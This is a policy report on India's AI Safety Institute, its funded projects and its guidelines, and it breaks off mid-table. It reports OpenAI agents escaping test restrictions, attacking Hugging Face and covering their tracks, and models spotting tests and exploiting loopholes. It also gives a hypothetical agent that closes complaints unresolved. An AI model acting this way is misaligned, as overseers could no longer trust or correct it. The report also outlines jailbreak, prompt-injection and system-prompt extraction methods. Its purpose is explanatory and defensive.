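# The IndiaAI Safety Institute's focus on local harms over frontier risk

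## What the IndiaAI Safety Institute is and what the dispute is about

The IndiaAI Safety Institute is an Indian government initiative for research on artificial intelligence (AI) safety. Ashwini Vaishnaw, the minister for electronics and information technology, announced it in New Delhi on 30 January 2025. Most of the event was about other AI plans, and Vaishnaw also launched a call for proposals to build Indian AI models. The government's account, the Press Information Bureau's *With robust and high end Common computing facility in place* (2025), opens with cheap computing power and the promise of an Indian-built model within months, and covers the institute in a few sentences further down.

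In those sentences his ministry, known as MeitY, gave the institute the broad job of addressing AI risks with universities, startups, industry and government departments. It was more specific about method: the institute's research is to draw on Indian datasets and fit India's "social, economic, cultural, and linguistic diversity". This is presumably because a filter that catches abuse in English may miss a caste slur in Bhojpuri, and a tester with only English data will not notice. Vaishnaw also promised a "techno-legal approach", which seems to mean legal rules backed by technical tools, though the ministry did not define the phrase.

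Official accounts differ on how far the institute has been set up. It belongs to the IndiaAI Mission, the government's five-year AI programme. In May 2025 IndiaAI, the division of MeitY that runs the mission, wrote that the institute "has been established", and in March 2026 the government magazine New India Samachar described it as already at work. But in October 2026 the mission's chief operating officer, Sudeep Shrivastava, still spoke of its formal constitution as something to come, according to *India must be part of AI safety regulation talks* (Ayush, 2026). For its first twenty months, the institute was closer to a programme of funded projects than to a separate organisation. Its critics and defenders are therefore arguing mainly about those projects and its published mandate.

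### Hub and spokes

MeitY chose a "hub and spoke" model for the institute, with a centre inside the IndiaAI Mission as the hub and outside organisations as the spokes. These organisations include the Indian Institutes of Technology, other universities, research bodies, companies and startups. On 9 May 2025, IndiaAI invited them to apply as partners through a call known as an "expression of interest". Each selected partner must set up its own "IndiaAI Safety Institute Cell". The institute divides the technical work among the cells according to each partner's expertise and the work it offered to do in its application.

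The institute is a network of university and company teams, each with an assignment. This design suits a government that wants to use expertise where it already exists. It also ties the agenda to the partners' skills. If few of them know how to test, say, a model's ability to break into computer networks, the institute will find it hard to do such testing, whatever its mandate.

The mandate IndiaAI set out in the same call has four parts. The institute is to drive research on Indian tools, benchmarks and measurement systems for reducing AI risks; write India-specific frameworks and guidelines; run training and awareness programmes; and "strengthen India's preparedness for next-generation AI systems". IndiaAI did not explain the last part, which is the only one that clearly concerns more than the AI systems Indians use today. It allows work on the most advanced models but does not require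 it.

### What an AI safety institute is

An AI safety institute is a government-backed technical body that tests AI models and develops methods for measuring their risks. The UK launched the first one on 2 November 2023, the second day of the first global AI Safety Summit, which it hosted at Bletchley Park. The institute grew out of a taskforce on the most advanced models that ministers had announced that April. Its task was "testing the safety of emerging types of AI", according to the UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*. Its mission, according to its founding document, the UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*, is to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from rapid advances in AI. The United States also announced an institute in November 2023, and Japan followed in February 2024.

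Araujo, Fort and Guest (2024), in *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes*, compared these three bodies and found that all were governmental and technical, with a mandate for the safety of advanced AI systems rather than AI in general. None had regulatory powers, so none could order a company to hold a model back.

Araujo and colleagues found that safety evaluations, which test how a model behaves and what it can do, are central to the institutes' work. The kind that matters most to the Indian dispute is the dangerous-capability evaluation, which measures whether a model can give substantial help with a severely harmful act or carry one out itself. To test cyber skills, for instance, an evaluator can give the model a practice network with known weaknesses and record how far it gets in breaking in. Britain's institute, now called the AI Security Institute, tests leading systems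 before their public release.

India endorsed the Bletchley declaration before it had a safety institute. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, it joined a ministerial statement on AI safety but was not among the ten countries that, with the European Union, signed up to an international network of safety institutes. A month later, in *The Importance of AI Safety Institutes*, Mohanty and Bharadwaj (2024) argued for an Indian institute, saying it could supply expertise for safety tools India was already building, help prevent burdensome regulation, and keep India involved in international discussions. In December 2024 the government told the Rajya Sabha, the upper house of Parliament, that it had consulted industry, academics, civil society and international bodies on the institute's scope and operating model.

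The Indian institute resembles the three first-wave bodies in most respects. The government set it up, its work is technical, and it has no power to regulate. It differs in focusing less on advanced systems. Araujo and colleagues partly anticipated this. Writing before the announcement, they suggested that a second wave of institutes might weigh innovation and the benefits of AI alongside safety, that developing countries might find this appealing, and that discussions in India might already reflect it. They also recorded some analysts' complaint that the first wave specialised too narrowly and risked neglecting fairness and bias. So departing from the British model does not by itself make the Indian emphasis a mistake. Whether it is one depends on which harms are likely in India and which of them an Indian institute could do something about.

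### Local harms, frontier risk and the overlap

Four terms carry most of the argument. The examples of harm below are hypothetical unless a source is named.

*Local harms* are harms that arise from the use of AI in India today, such as deepfakes (fabricated but realistic video, images or audio), caste and gender bias, and failures in Indian languages. For example, if developers train a farming advice app mostly on records of male landowners, it may recommend crops that need more land, credit or equipment than a woman with a small plot has. IndiaAI selected a project on gender bias in agricultural AI in its second funding round (Press Information Bureau, 2025).

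*Frontier risk* is the risk of severe harm from the capabilities of frontier models, whether people misuse them or the models cause the harm themselves. A frontier model is a general-purpose model at or near the highest capability available at the time, so a frontier model one year may be ordinary the next. For example, a gang could use such a model to find an unknown flaw in a state electricity company's software and cut off power to Pune until someone pays a ransom.

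*Catastrophic risk*, the upper end of frontier risk, is the risk of mass casualties or comparable damage. The most common example is a biological attack. Someone with little training might, for instance, use a model's help to grow a dangerous pathogen and then release it on Mumbai's suburban trains. At Bletchley, India and the other signatories accepted that harm on this scale was possible. The UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) refers to "potential for serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional", and names cybersecurity and biotechnology as areas of special concern.

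*Misalignment* means that an AI system pursues aims its developers or users did not intend. Dasgupta's *Anthropic to set up India lab to apply AI to citizen services* (December 2026) reports that the American AI company Anthropic plans an applied AI lab in India, whose first projects could include government portals such as those for paying property tax. Suppose a city put an AI agent on such a portal, told it to reduce the number of open complaints, and found a month later that it had been closing complaints without resolving them. That would be misalignment on a small scale. The concern about frontier models is that the same failure could occur in a more capable system with wider access. Hindustan Times' *India must urgently get its own AI Safety Institute* (October 2026) reports that in July 2026, models belonging to OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, attacked Hugging Face, a platform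 that AI developers around the world use. It adds that OpenAI later admitted its agents had broken out of the restrictions on a test and tried to cover their tracks.

A single event can easily be both a local harm and a frontier risk, because "local" refers to where and when the harm happens, while "frontier" refers to the capability that makes it possible. People often talk about them as two ends of one scale, which is misleading.

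A criminal could use a frontier model to break into a state pension database in Maharashtra, which he could not have done alone, and take pensioners' names, account details and relatives' phone numbers. He could then use an ordinary voice-cloning tool to ring the pensioners in Marathi, in what sounds like a son's or daughter's voice, and ask them to approve a transfer. This is clearly a local harm, since the victims and the language are Indian and the second half of the crime is a deepfake, but the break-in depended on a frontier capability. An institute that worked only on detecting fake Marathi speech might catch the calls but would learn nothing about the model used in the break-in, while one that tested only cyber capabilities might learn about the model but would miss the calls.

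Some official documents already don't keep local harms and frontier risk separate. The Bletchley signatories listed disinformation, which is usually treated in India as a local harm, among the risks that frontier systems may amplify. In November 2026, India's cyber incident agency, CERT-In, published AI auditing guidelines that would grade systems partly by how severe their impact could be and how sensitive their data is, according to Mint's *Centre issues transparency, safety guidelines for AI*. The theft of a pension database would plainly matter on such a scale, whichever model the thief had used. CERT-In also asks companies to report AI-related security breaches within six hours.

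### One mission, separate pillars

The Indian government funds safety research and model building through the same programme. The Cabinet approved the IndiaAI Mission in March 2024 with an outlay of Rs 10,371.92 crore. A crore is ten million, so that is a little under Rs 104 billion. PMINDIA, the prime minister's website, set out seven components, usually called pillars:

- **Compute Capacity**: at least 10,000 graphics processors, the chips that train and run AI models, for startups and researchers to share.
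- **Innovation Centre**: development of Indian large multimodal models (models that handle images or sound as well as text) and of models for particular sectors.
- **Datasets Platform**: a single point of access to non-personal data.
- **Application Development Initiative**: AI applications for problems that ministries and state departments put forward.
- **FutureSkills**: more university courses in AI, and training labs in smaller cities.
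- **Startup Financing**: funding for young AI companies.
- **Safe & Trusted AI**: responsible-AI projects, Indian safety tools, guidelines, and checklists with which innovators can assess themselves.

The safety institute falls under the last pillar. The Cabinet gave model building to the Innovation Centre. By November 2026 the mission's accounts listed this work separately as "IndiaAI Foundation Models", with a figure of Rs 1,971.37 crore, according to a table in the Financial Express article *Inside India's Rs 10,372 crore AI push to reduce Silicon Valley reliance*. The work produces sovereign models, meaning AI models built in India with public support and intended to be under Indian control. One of them, EKA-1, which the Bengaluru company Socket AI developed for mathematics, coding and reasoning, came out that month. India still relies heavily on foreign companies for the most advanced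 models.

The two pillars share a ministry and an implementing division, and were presented at the same event on 30 January 2025, but the Cabinet's description does not link them. It provides for innovators to assess themselves with checklists and does not mention the safety pillar testing the models that the mission pays for. MeitY could add that link, since nothing in the design forbids it. Until it does, readers cannot assume that the safety institute has tested a publicly funded model, or that the institute's priorities shape what model builders have to demonstrate.

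Indian startups can also download foreign open-weight models without dealing with either pillar. A model is open-weight if its developer has published the trained parameters, so anyone with the hardware can run a copy. DeepSeek, a Chinese model, is one example, and at the January event Vaishnaw said it could run on Indian servers after security checks.

### Three views and two questions

On one view, the institute has its priorities right, because deepfakes, biased systems and tools that fail in Indian languages are hurting people now, and a government with limited money for AI safety should begin with them. Official statements lean toward this view. *AI regulation framework in a month, safety and deepfakes key focus* (The New Indian Express, 2026) reports that in October 2026 Vaishnaw promised a consultation paper on AI regulation within a month and named deepfakes as a major focus, calling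 them a "nuisance which can cause huge problems in society".

Others hold that India must be able to test frontier models itself. The Hindustan Times article argues that foreign companies and institutes will soon set the standards for powerful AI, and that India currently cannot check either the standards or the models. It also calls for an Indian body to test whether models work in Indian languages and contexts, so the two sides are closer than their slogans suggest. Officials are not all focused on local harms alone. Shrivastava cited Anthropic's restricted Mythos model and the attack on Hugging Face as evidence of a "dire need" for guardrails.

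Civil-liberties critics object to both agendas. When police forces or welfare departments use AI on citizens, the state itself may cause the harm, and an institute inside a ministry is badly placed to investigate it. In the critics' view, the main omission is scrutiny of the state's own use of AI, and adding frontier tests to the work on deepfakes would not fix that.

Much of the disagreement between the first two views depends on two questions that evidence can help answer. The first is whether frontier risk reaches a country that does not build frontier models. If it does, through foreign services, open-weight downloads or attacks from abroad, India cannot leave the matter to the countries where the developers are based. The second is whether the gap in the institute's work reflects a choice or a lack of capacity. If the government has weighed frontier risk and put it second, it would need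 to be persuaded to change its priorities. But changing them on paper would do little if the government first needs the people, computing power and access to run the tests.

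## What the safety projects and official guidelines count as risk

By July 2026 the Indian government had approved 13 research projects under the Safe and Trusted AI pillar, which has Rs 20.46 crore, about 0.2% of the mission's budget, according to the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology's *Progress of IndiaAI Mission* (2024). IndiaAI chose eight of them in a first round in 2024. The Press Information Bureau's *Opportunity for Indian Academic and R&D Institutes, Startups, Autonomous bodies & Companies* (2024) lists five themes for the second round: watermarking and labelling of AI-generated content, ethical frameworks, risk management for AI in public services, stress-testing tools, and deepfake detection. A committee that included technical experts picked five projects from more than 400 proposals, according to Lokmat Times' *IndiaAI scales up safe AI efforts with cutting-edge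 solutions for Deepfake Detection* (2025).

IndiaAI set the themes of both rounds before the safety institute existed, so the institute inherited its agenda. IndiaAI opened the second round on 10 December 2024, and Vaishnaw announced the institute seven weeks later, ten days before applications closed. The 13 projects show what officials considered AI safety research when they created the institute, but are weaker evidence of what its own staff would have chosen.

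### Thirteen projects and the harms they name

The table classifies each project by the harm named in its published aim, even if its method could have other uses. A project would count as frontier risk if its aim mentioned weapons, large cyberattacks, loss of control over AI systems or the capabilities of the most advanced models. The aims of the first eight projects come from an annex published by the Press Information Bureau, and those of the other five come from Lokmat Times. IIT stands for Indian Institute of Technology, IIIT for Indian Institute of Information Technology and NIT for National Institute of Technology. TEC is the Telecommunication Engineering Centre, a government standards body.

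| Round | Institution | Aim | Type of risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | IIT Jodhpur | Make open-source generative models forget chosen material | None named |
| 1 | IIT Roorkee | Generate synthetic data and adjust training to reduce bias | Bias |
| 1 | NIT Raipur | Reduce bias in medical image analysis and diagnosis | Bias |
| 1 | DIAT Pune and Mindgraph Technology | Analyse human activity in crowds, for security, with interpretable results | Opacity and privacy |
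| 1 | IIT Delhi, IIIT Delhi, IIT Dharwad and TEC | Train models across separate datasets, even when some participants are hostile | Privacy and data security |
| 1 | IIIT Delhi and TEC | Certify the fairness of AI systems in three steps | Bias |
| 1 | Civic Data Labs | ParakhAI, a toolkit for involving citizens in audits of automated decisions | Unaccountable decisions |
| 1 | Amrita Vishwa Vidyapeetham and TEC | Track-LLM, to fill gaps in testing language models in actual use | None named |
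| 2 | IIT Jodhpur and IIT Madras | Saakshya, a framework for deepfake detection and governance | Deepfakes |
| 2 | IIT Mandi and Himachal Pradesh's forensic directorate | AI Vishleshak, to detect audio-visual deepfakes and forged signatures | Deepfakes |
| 2 | IIT Kharagpur | Detect cloned voices in real time | Deepfakes |
| 2 | Digital Futures Lab and Karya | Measure gender bias in agricultural language models | Bias |
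| 2 | Globals ITES and IIIT Dharwad | Anvil, a penetration-testing tool for language models | None named |

Four projects deal with bias, three with deepfakes, two with privacy and one with accountability for automated decisions. The other three do not specify a particular harm, and no project mentions a frontier risk.

Press coverage has made the list look narrower than it is. In July 2026 Jitin Prasada, the junior IT minister, answered a question about deepfakes in the Lok Sabha, the lower house of Parliament. ETV Bharat's *Govt Strengthens Rules To Curb AI Deepfakes* (2026) reported that he said the government had approved 13 projects "for deepfake detection". Going by the itemised lists, only three of the 13 are about deepfakes, and 13 is probably the total for the whole programme.

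Projects under the same label also vary. The Pune project, from a defence institute and a company, is in effect a surveillance tool whose operators would be able to see why it flagged someone. The Delhi and Dharwad project is closer to computer security. It concerns federated learning, in which several hospitals, for example, train one model together. Each hospital trains on its own patients' records and sends only the resulting changes in the model to a central server, which combines them. A hostile participant can send false changes and corrupt the model for everyone. A simple defence is for the server to take the median of the changes instead of the average, so that one extreme value has little effect. The team's task is to develop methods that still perform well under such attacks.

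Saakshya, one of the deepfake projects, is meant to use several AI agents that look up stored material before reaching a judgement. Another, AI Vishleshak, has the most obvious user, since a state forensic laboratory is a partner. Its designers want detection to be explainable, presumably because an examiner may have to defend a finding in court.

The published accounts describe the projects' aims more than their results. Reporting on Prasada's answer in August 2026, Biometric Update's *India highlights deepfake detection projects as social media rules take effect* gives the purpose of the three deepfake projects but no detection rates. Such rates would mean little without a good Indian test set, because a detector that catches 95% of fake English speech might catch far fewer fakes in Maithili, or on a compressed WhatsApp voice note. IIT Jodhpur has a part in two of the 13 projects. Mayank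 Vatsa, a professor there, complained in October 2026 that India lacks its own AI benchmarks, according to Business Standard's *India must be part of AI safety regulation talks*.

### Machine unlearning

Of the projects' methods, IIT Jodhpur's, called unlearning, could most easily serve a different purpose. Suppose a language model has memorised a woman's home address from a web page, and she wants it removed. Deleting the page from the training data would not change the finished model, because training has already spread the information across its parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output. Retraining from scratch without the page would work, but it is very expensive. Unlearning tries to get the same result by adjusting the existing model.

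The adjustment reverses ordinary training for a small part of the data. A language model learns by predicting the next word, or more exactly the next token, a word or piece of one. Its error on a text of $T$ tokens is the loss:

$$\ell(x;\theta) = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the parameters and $p_\theta$ for the probability that the model gives to the token that comes next. The loss on that token is about 0.1 if the model gives it a probability of 0.9, and about 4.6 if the probability is only 0.01. Training lowers the loss by changing the parameters a little at a time.

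For unlearning, engineers divide the data into a forget set $D_f$, here the texts with the woman's address, and a retain set $D_r$, a sample of everything the model should still know. The ministry's one-sentence description of the Jodhpur project gives no algorithm. The simplest one, often called gradient difference, minimises

$$J(\theta) = L_r(\theta) - \lambda L_f(\theta)$$

where $L_r$ is the average loss on the retain set, $L_f$ the average loss on the forget set, and $\lambda$ a number that sets how hard to push. Because of the minus sign, making $J$ smaller means making $L_f$ larger. Each step changes the parameters as follows, with $\eta$ as the step size:

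$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\left(\nabla L_r - \lambda \nabla L_f\right)$$

The first term pulls the model towards predicting the retained texts well. The second pushes it towards predicting the address badly.

Because the loss on the forget set has no upper limit, the procedure can keep raising it until the damage spreads to the rest of the model, which then produces nonsense. The retain term and a small $\lambda$ limit this damage. Engineers also have to decide when to stop. The sensible target is the loss of a model that never saw the address. If the loss goes far above that, the model gives the correct address such a low probability that an observer could tell someone had removed it. This balance is the hard part of the project, whose stated aim is targeted unlearning with as little harm as possible to overall performance.

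The mathematics of the Jodhpur method is the same whatever the forget set contains. An engineer could put laboratory methods for making a pathogen spread more easily in the forget set and general biology in the retain set, and the method would then be a safeguard against catastrophic misuse. But a vaccine researcher needs much of the knowledge that a bioterrorist needs, so the two sets overlap, and the engineer has to decide how much useful biology to lose. The removal can also fail to last, because anyone who has a model's weights can train it further on the missing material, and the model can relearn it with much less effort than it took to learn the first time. This matters especially for Jodhpur because its project is about open-source models, whose weights people can download.

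The project may give India a few researchers who know how to remove dangerous knowledge from a model. They would still need someone with a background in biosecurity to decide what belongs in the forget set, and the published aim does not specify its contents.

### Anvil and the testing of language models

Lokmat Times describes Anvil in one sentence, as a penetration testing and evaluation tool that will assess the safety of large language models and other generative systems. Its builders are the company Globals ITES and IIIT Dharwad. It presumably falls under the second call's stress-testing theme, for which IndiaAI wanted tools that show how models perform in "extreme scenarios" and find their vulnerabilities.

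A penetration test is an attack on a computer system that the system's owner has authorised. When the system is a language model, most of the attack consists of text. Suppose a bank in Hubballi has a chatbot that answers customers in Kannada and can look up their accounts. The testers first settle whether they may attack only the model or also the account system behind it. They might then try a jailbreak, which is a request worded to make the model drop its rules, perhaps by presenting it as a scene in a play. They might also try prompt injection, which means hiding an instruction in material the model will read. For example, an uploaded PDF could contain a line in white type telling the chatbot to show the last ten accounts it opened. Finally, they can try to make the model repeat personal data from its training or its own confidential instructions.

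Testers have to run each attack many times, because a model can refuse a request once and comply the next time. A person or a second model then grades the answers, and the main result is the share of attempts that succeed. A low share can be misleading, because a criminal with a script can easily make 100 attempts. If an attack works in 3% of independent attempts, the chance that it works at least once in 100 is $1 - 0.97^{100}$, or about 95%.

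A test of this kind measures whether an attacker can get past a model's safeguards, while a dangerous-capability evaluation measures how much the model would help an attacker who did. The two can give opposite results. A small chatbot for farmers might fail every penetration test and still be useless to someone who wants to break into a power grid, while a frontier model might resist nearly every attack but greatly help the rare attacker who succeeds. Testers of frontier models need both measurements, and to measure dangerous capabilities they usually have to switch off the safeguards or get the developer to do so.

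Anvil's public description doesn't specify which attacks its builders will write, so it isn't yet clear what Anvil will measure. They could write attacks that extract Aadhaar numbers (India's national identity numbers) or attacks that elicit instructions for malware. Results for the strongest models would be harder to interpret. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence on advanced AI that drew on more than 100 experts, finds that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in tests (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). A clean result may therefore only mean that the model noticed it was being tested.

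### Loss of control in the governance guidelines

MeitY published the *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2025) in November 2025. A drafting committee under Balaraman Ravindran, a professor at IIT Madras, wrote them, and they are the fullest official statement of which AI risks India recognises. The committee lists six categories:

- **Malicious uses**, such as deepfakes, data poisoning and manipulated inputs to critical infrastructure.
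- **Bias and discrimination**, for example when inaccurate data costs someone a job.
- **Transparency failures**, such as the use of personal data without consent.
- **Systemic risks**, by which the committee means disruption of the AI supply chain through market concentration, geopolitical instability or changes in regulation.
- **Loss of control** over AI systems, which could disrupt public order and safety.
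- **National security**, including disinformation, cyberattacks on critical infrastructure and lethal autonomous weapons.

Loss of control is on the list but missing from the shorter one in the overview near the front, which has the other five. The omission was probably a drafting slip, since the committee later gives loss of control its own subsection and recommendation. But a minister or executive who reads only the overview will not learn that the government recognises the risk.

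No category covers biological or chemical weapons, although India accepted at Bletchley that biotechnology was an area of special concern. The omission is harder to explain as an oversight because, as Bengio and colleagues record, several AI companies had already added safeguards to new models by the time the Guidelines came out. They did so because tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop such weapons. The committee's examples of "malicious uses" and "national security" risks include no biological or chemical weapons, though an official could argue that both categories are broad enough to include a pathogen.

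The committee treats loss of control more seriously than the project list might suggest. In its introduction, it cites speculation by some experts that AI will outperform people at scientific research and other work within a decade, and asks what that would mean for governance. It later warns that advanced systems may create "covert protocols" or cooperate in ways that worsen security problems and cause a disruptive loss of control.

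The committee's remedies are more conventional. It says a person should be able to review an AI system's output at critical decision points and override it before it does harm. For systems that work too fast for human review, such as high-speed share trading, it suggests circuit breakers or built-in limits. It also wants monitoring, audit trails and regular tests, especially in critical sectors. These measures would help with an AI agent that closes citizens' complaints without resolving them, because a supervisor could see in the log what had happened. They would help less if the system interfered with the log, because reviewers rely on it. In the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI's agents tried to cover their tracks. The committee recognised the danger of covert behaviour but did not ask anyone to test models for it.

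The committee did not explicitly assign frontier risk to the safety institute either. It wants the institute to test AI systems for risks, analyse emerging ones and represent India in the international network of safety institutes. That mandate is broad enough to include frontier work, but the topics the committee names are familiar. It wants forecasting research to cover online safety, privacy, data governance, labour and competition, and it calls for promoting tools that reduce bias, test fairness and explain decisions. It adds that existing work on unlearning, bias and privacy "should also continue". The action plan places tools against bias and deepfakes in the short term and scenario planning for future risks in the long term.

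Two of the committee's general principles give frontier risk a lower priority, whether or not the committee intended this. One is that India should regulate the applications of AI through sectoral regulators and leave the underlying technology alone. This works well for a biased credit score, which the Reserve Bank of India can take up with the lender, but badly for a model that can find unknown flaws in software, because that ability exists before anyone applies it and doesn't fall within any one sector. The power regulator, the telecom regulator and the central bank would each have reason to worry about such a model, but none would have a clear duty to test it.

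The other principle is that India's risk framework should rest on "empirical evidence of harm", which the committee proposes to collect in a national database of AI incidents. This guards against copying foreign fears, and it would bring in harms that foreign researchers overlook. But an incident database records only what has already gone wrong. For a harm that may happen once and kill thousands, that evidence comes too late. Bengio and colleagues call this the "evidence dilemma", because governments that act early may lock in measures that do not work, while governments that wait may leave people exposed. The committee mostly favours waiting, but it also tells regulators to give priority to threats to life, which can include threats that have not yet caused harm. Dangerous-capability evaluations are one way to get evidence of such a threat before anyone is harmed.

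### What the techno-legal approach can enforce

The committee also defined the "techno-legal approach" that Vaishnaw had promised in January 2025. It means building legal requirements into a system's design so that the technology itself enforces them. The government returned to the idea in a January 2026 white paper on techno-legal governance.

The committee's main example is the Data Empowerment and Protection Architecture (DEPA). It comes from Indian finance, where people use digital consent tokens to permit the sharing of their data. Applied to AI training, it would help protect personal data as it goes into a model and leave a record for auditors. The committee acknowledges that privacy technology can lower a model's performance and that the scheme has only a limited role in governing what happens after training.

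Frontier risk arises almost entirely after training. A consent token works because software can easily check whether a person agreed. "Do not help a stranger to sabotage a water plant" is also a rule, but no software can verify in advance that a model will obey it in every possible conversation. Labels on synthetic media, which India made compulsory for online platforms in February 2026, are closer to the consent token because a platform can check whether a label is there. Enforcing rules through software therefore suits the harms that the 13 projects address better than it suits frontier risk. It could still help with frontier risk in a limited way, for instance through a circuit breaker that cuts off an AI agent when it leaves its permitted network, provided someone has first tested whether the agent can get around it.

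### Vaishnaw's foreword on dangerous capabilities

Vaishnaw's short foreword to the 2026 report by Bengio and colleagues is the official text that comes closest to the vocabulary of frontier safety. He writes that the report highlights "model evaluations, dangerous capability thresholds and 'if-then' safety commitments" as practical ways to reduce serious failures.

A dangerous-capability threshold is a level of ability that a developer or government sets in advance. For example, a company might decide that a model has reached the threshold if people with no training in biology get much further in planning a pathogen with its help than without it. Under an if-then commitment, the company will not release a model that tests show has reached the threshold until certain safeguards are in place. This system depends on someone being able to run the tests.

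Vaishnaw was describing the report's contents and did not say that India would set thresholds or carry out evaluations, so the foreword can't be cited as an Indian commitment to do either. Elsewhere in the foreword, he ties AI safety in India and the Global South to inclusion and institutional readiness, and asks for fair access to computing power and data. He also writes that the world's risk management is still immature and that its gaps must be closed "alongside innovation".

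Bengio and colleagues had narrowed the report's scope that year to risks at the frontier of AI capability, leaving out bias and privacy, which the previous edition had covered. Six of the 13 Indian projects are about those two subjects. The report still covered deepfakes, under AI-generated content and criminal activity, alongside cyberattacks, biological and chemical risks, and loss of control. India also had a nominee on the report's expert panel. Its government has thus associated itself with an account of AI risk that overlaps little with the research it funds.

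### Recognised in documents, missing from the projects

On the published record, the Indian government recognises frontier risk but has not funded a project to study it. The Guidelines include loss of control and attacks on infrastructure but not biological weapons. The Jodhpur project and Anvil could still prove useful against frontier risk, though only if their teams take them in that direction. Themes such as stress testing also did not rule out proposals on dangerous capabilities. Without the list of rejected proposals, outsiders cannot tell whether the committee turned such work down or nobody proposed it.

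Official language shifted further in late 2026. Hindustan Times' *Govt to issue consultation paper on a new AI law* reported that Vaishnaw said on 23 October that the risks of AI had crossed a threshold and a law was now needed. He also said there must be some way of "stopping things if they go out of control". A year earlier, the drafting committee had seen no need for a separate law. In mid-November, NDTV Profit's *AI Models May Need To Pass Tests Before Launch* cited unnamed sources as saying that the government was weighing separate safety requirements for the most powerful models. That would be a clear departure from regulating only applications.

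A week later the consultation paper was still being vetted internally, according to NDTV's *AI Liability Framework, Safety Institute*. Officials told the broadcaster that they were planning testing standards and that a safety institute was "also being considered", almost 22 months after Vaishnaw had announced one. Mint's *AI governance*, an opinion article that reviewed the first year of the Guidelines, said work to make the institute operational was still under way. The institute may therefore not be ready to test the most powerful models under a new law.

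Elsewhere in the ministry, the cyber incident agency CERT-In has obtained access to Anthropic's frontier model Mythos and is using it in small, controlled experiments to find software vulnerabilities, according to The Indian Express' *Centre's key cybersecurity agency secures access to Anthropic's Mythos AI model*. The model runs on outside servers, so the agency keeps the datasets small to avoid exposing sensitive government data. This defensive work may teach officials a good deal about what Mythos can do, but it does not measure how much the model would help an attacker.

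## What India asks of the startups it funds to build models

The Indian government has little say over how Anthropic tests Mythos, but it can attach conditions to its own funding. Since 2025 it has been paying Indian companies and universities to build models, choosing them through a competition with published criteria. The criteria show what officials thought applicants should demonstrate before receiving public funds.

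IndiaAI opened the competition on 30 January 2025, the day Vaishnaw announced the safety institute. domain-b's *India gets into AI mode, plans to build own LLM* (2025) presented the plan as a reaction to a capable, low-cost model that a Chinese startup had just released. IndiaAI wanted foundation models, which are trained on broad data and can be adapted by other developers to many tasks. The models could be large or small and handle images or sound as well as text, but developers had to train them on Indian datasets and design them for fields such as healthcare, education and farming. The developer would keep the intellectual property, and the government would get a perpetual licence for public use of the models it funded.

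### The seven headings

Janmabhumi, a Malayalam newspaper, reprinted the call in English at length. Its version closely matches domain-b's paraphrase, and the same seven headings appear in the ministry's press release, MeitY's *Union Minister of Electronics & IT, Railways and I&B announces major initiatives* (2025), so the reprint is very probably accurate. Reviewers were to judge each proposal on:

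1. The team, including its research record and whether it had built models before.
2. Approach and strategy, meaning the model's design, the source and quality of the data, ways to save time and money, and a plan for maintaining the model.
3. Timelines and milestones, which had to be "aggressive but realistic".
4. Use cases that address social problems on a large scale.
5. Ethical considerations.
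6. Scalability and sustainability, including performance on industry benchmarks.
7. Financial viability, including co-funding and value for money.

Under the fifth heading, applicants had to commit to "fairness, inclusivity, and bias mitigation" and follow guidelines on data protection, security and ethical AI. They also had to comply with Indian law, in particular the Digital Personal Data Protection Act of 2023 and the older Information Technology Act. Each proposal needed a section on measures for fairness, transparency and privacy. The ministry's press release reduced these requirements to the two Acts and bias mitigation.

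Officials did not always mention ethics when they explained the call. The invitation to IndiaAI's online briefing for applicants on 11 February 2025 listed the criteria but left out the ethics heading. In a question session for applicants, Abhishek Singh, then IndiaAI's chief executive, stressed sectoral problems, Indian data and sustainability, according to Outlook Business' *AI Models Seeking Govt Funding Must Address Sector Specific Problems*. This doesn't show that reviewers ignored ethics, since any summary leaves things out. But a startup that attended the briefing had four days until the first deadline, and it would have made sense to spend them on the criteria officials mentioned.

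### What an applicant could leave out

An applicant could satisfy all seven headings without saying whether its model might help someone make a weapon or break into a network. Applicants also did not have to hire people to test the model by attacking it, plan for misalignment, protect the model's weights from theft or promise to report serious incidents.

The general wording could be read to cover some of this. "Robustness" appears under scalability, and an applicant could have taken it to include resistance to jailbreaks, though IndiaAI placed it next to accuracy in a line about benchmark performance. "Security" appears under ethics, between data protection and ethical AI guidelines, where it most naturally means data security. The duty to obey all relevant regulations also brings in some rules that IndiaAI did not spell out. Jain and Thakur, policy staff in the office of the government's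 Principal Scientific Adviser, point out in a 2026 white paper that the data protection law requires reasonable safeguards against breaches of personal data. Stealing a training set of medical records would trigger that law, but stealing only the weights might not. If a chatbot gave a user working instructions for a nerve agent, there would be no breach of a computer system to report.

A startup that planned to filter pathogen research out of its training data and pay a biosecurity specialist to question the finished model would have earned no obvious credit for this under the published headings. The plan could even have counted against the startup, since the work takes time and money and reviewers were looking for fast schedules and low costs.

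The government describes deepfakes as a priority, but none of the call's seven headings mentions them, watermarks, or safeguards against voice cloning. One of the companies IndiaAI later chose, Gan AI, is building a text-to-speech model that it hopes will be "superhuman", and another, Avataar AI, is working on video generation. Better synthetic speech would help people who cannot read, but it would also make it easier to impersonate their relatives on the phone. The safety pillar is paying IIT Kharagpur to detect cloned voices. The obvious step would be to require Gan AI to give Kharagpur early samples of its output to train the detector. IndiaAI may have arranged something like this informally, but the call did not require applicants to offer it.

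### The European code as a comparison

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice describes in detail what the European Union expects from developers of the most capable models. Independent experts drafted the code, and the European Commission published it in July 2025. Developers sign it voluntarily to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety and security chapter sets out a procedure that a company follows for each model.

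The company first writes a framework that defines levels of risk and states which it will accept. It then looks for severe risks, always including four: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation of people. It tests the model for each risk, trying hard to draw out what the model can do, and normally uses outside evaluators too. If the risk is too high, the company adds safeguards or holds the model back. It reports its reasoning to the AI Office, the Commission's enforcement body, and keeps monitoring the model after release.

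| Subject | Nearest wording in the Indian call | EU code's safety chapter |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | None | Test for help with weapons and cyberattacks |
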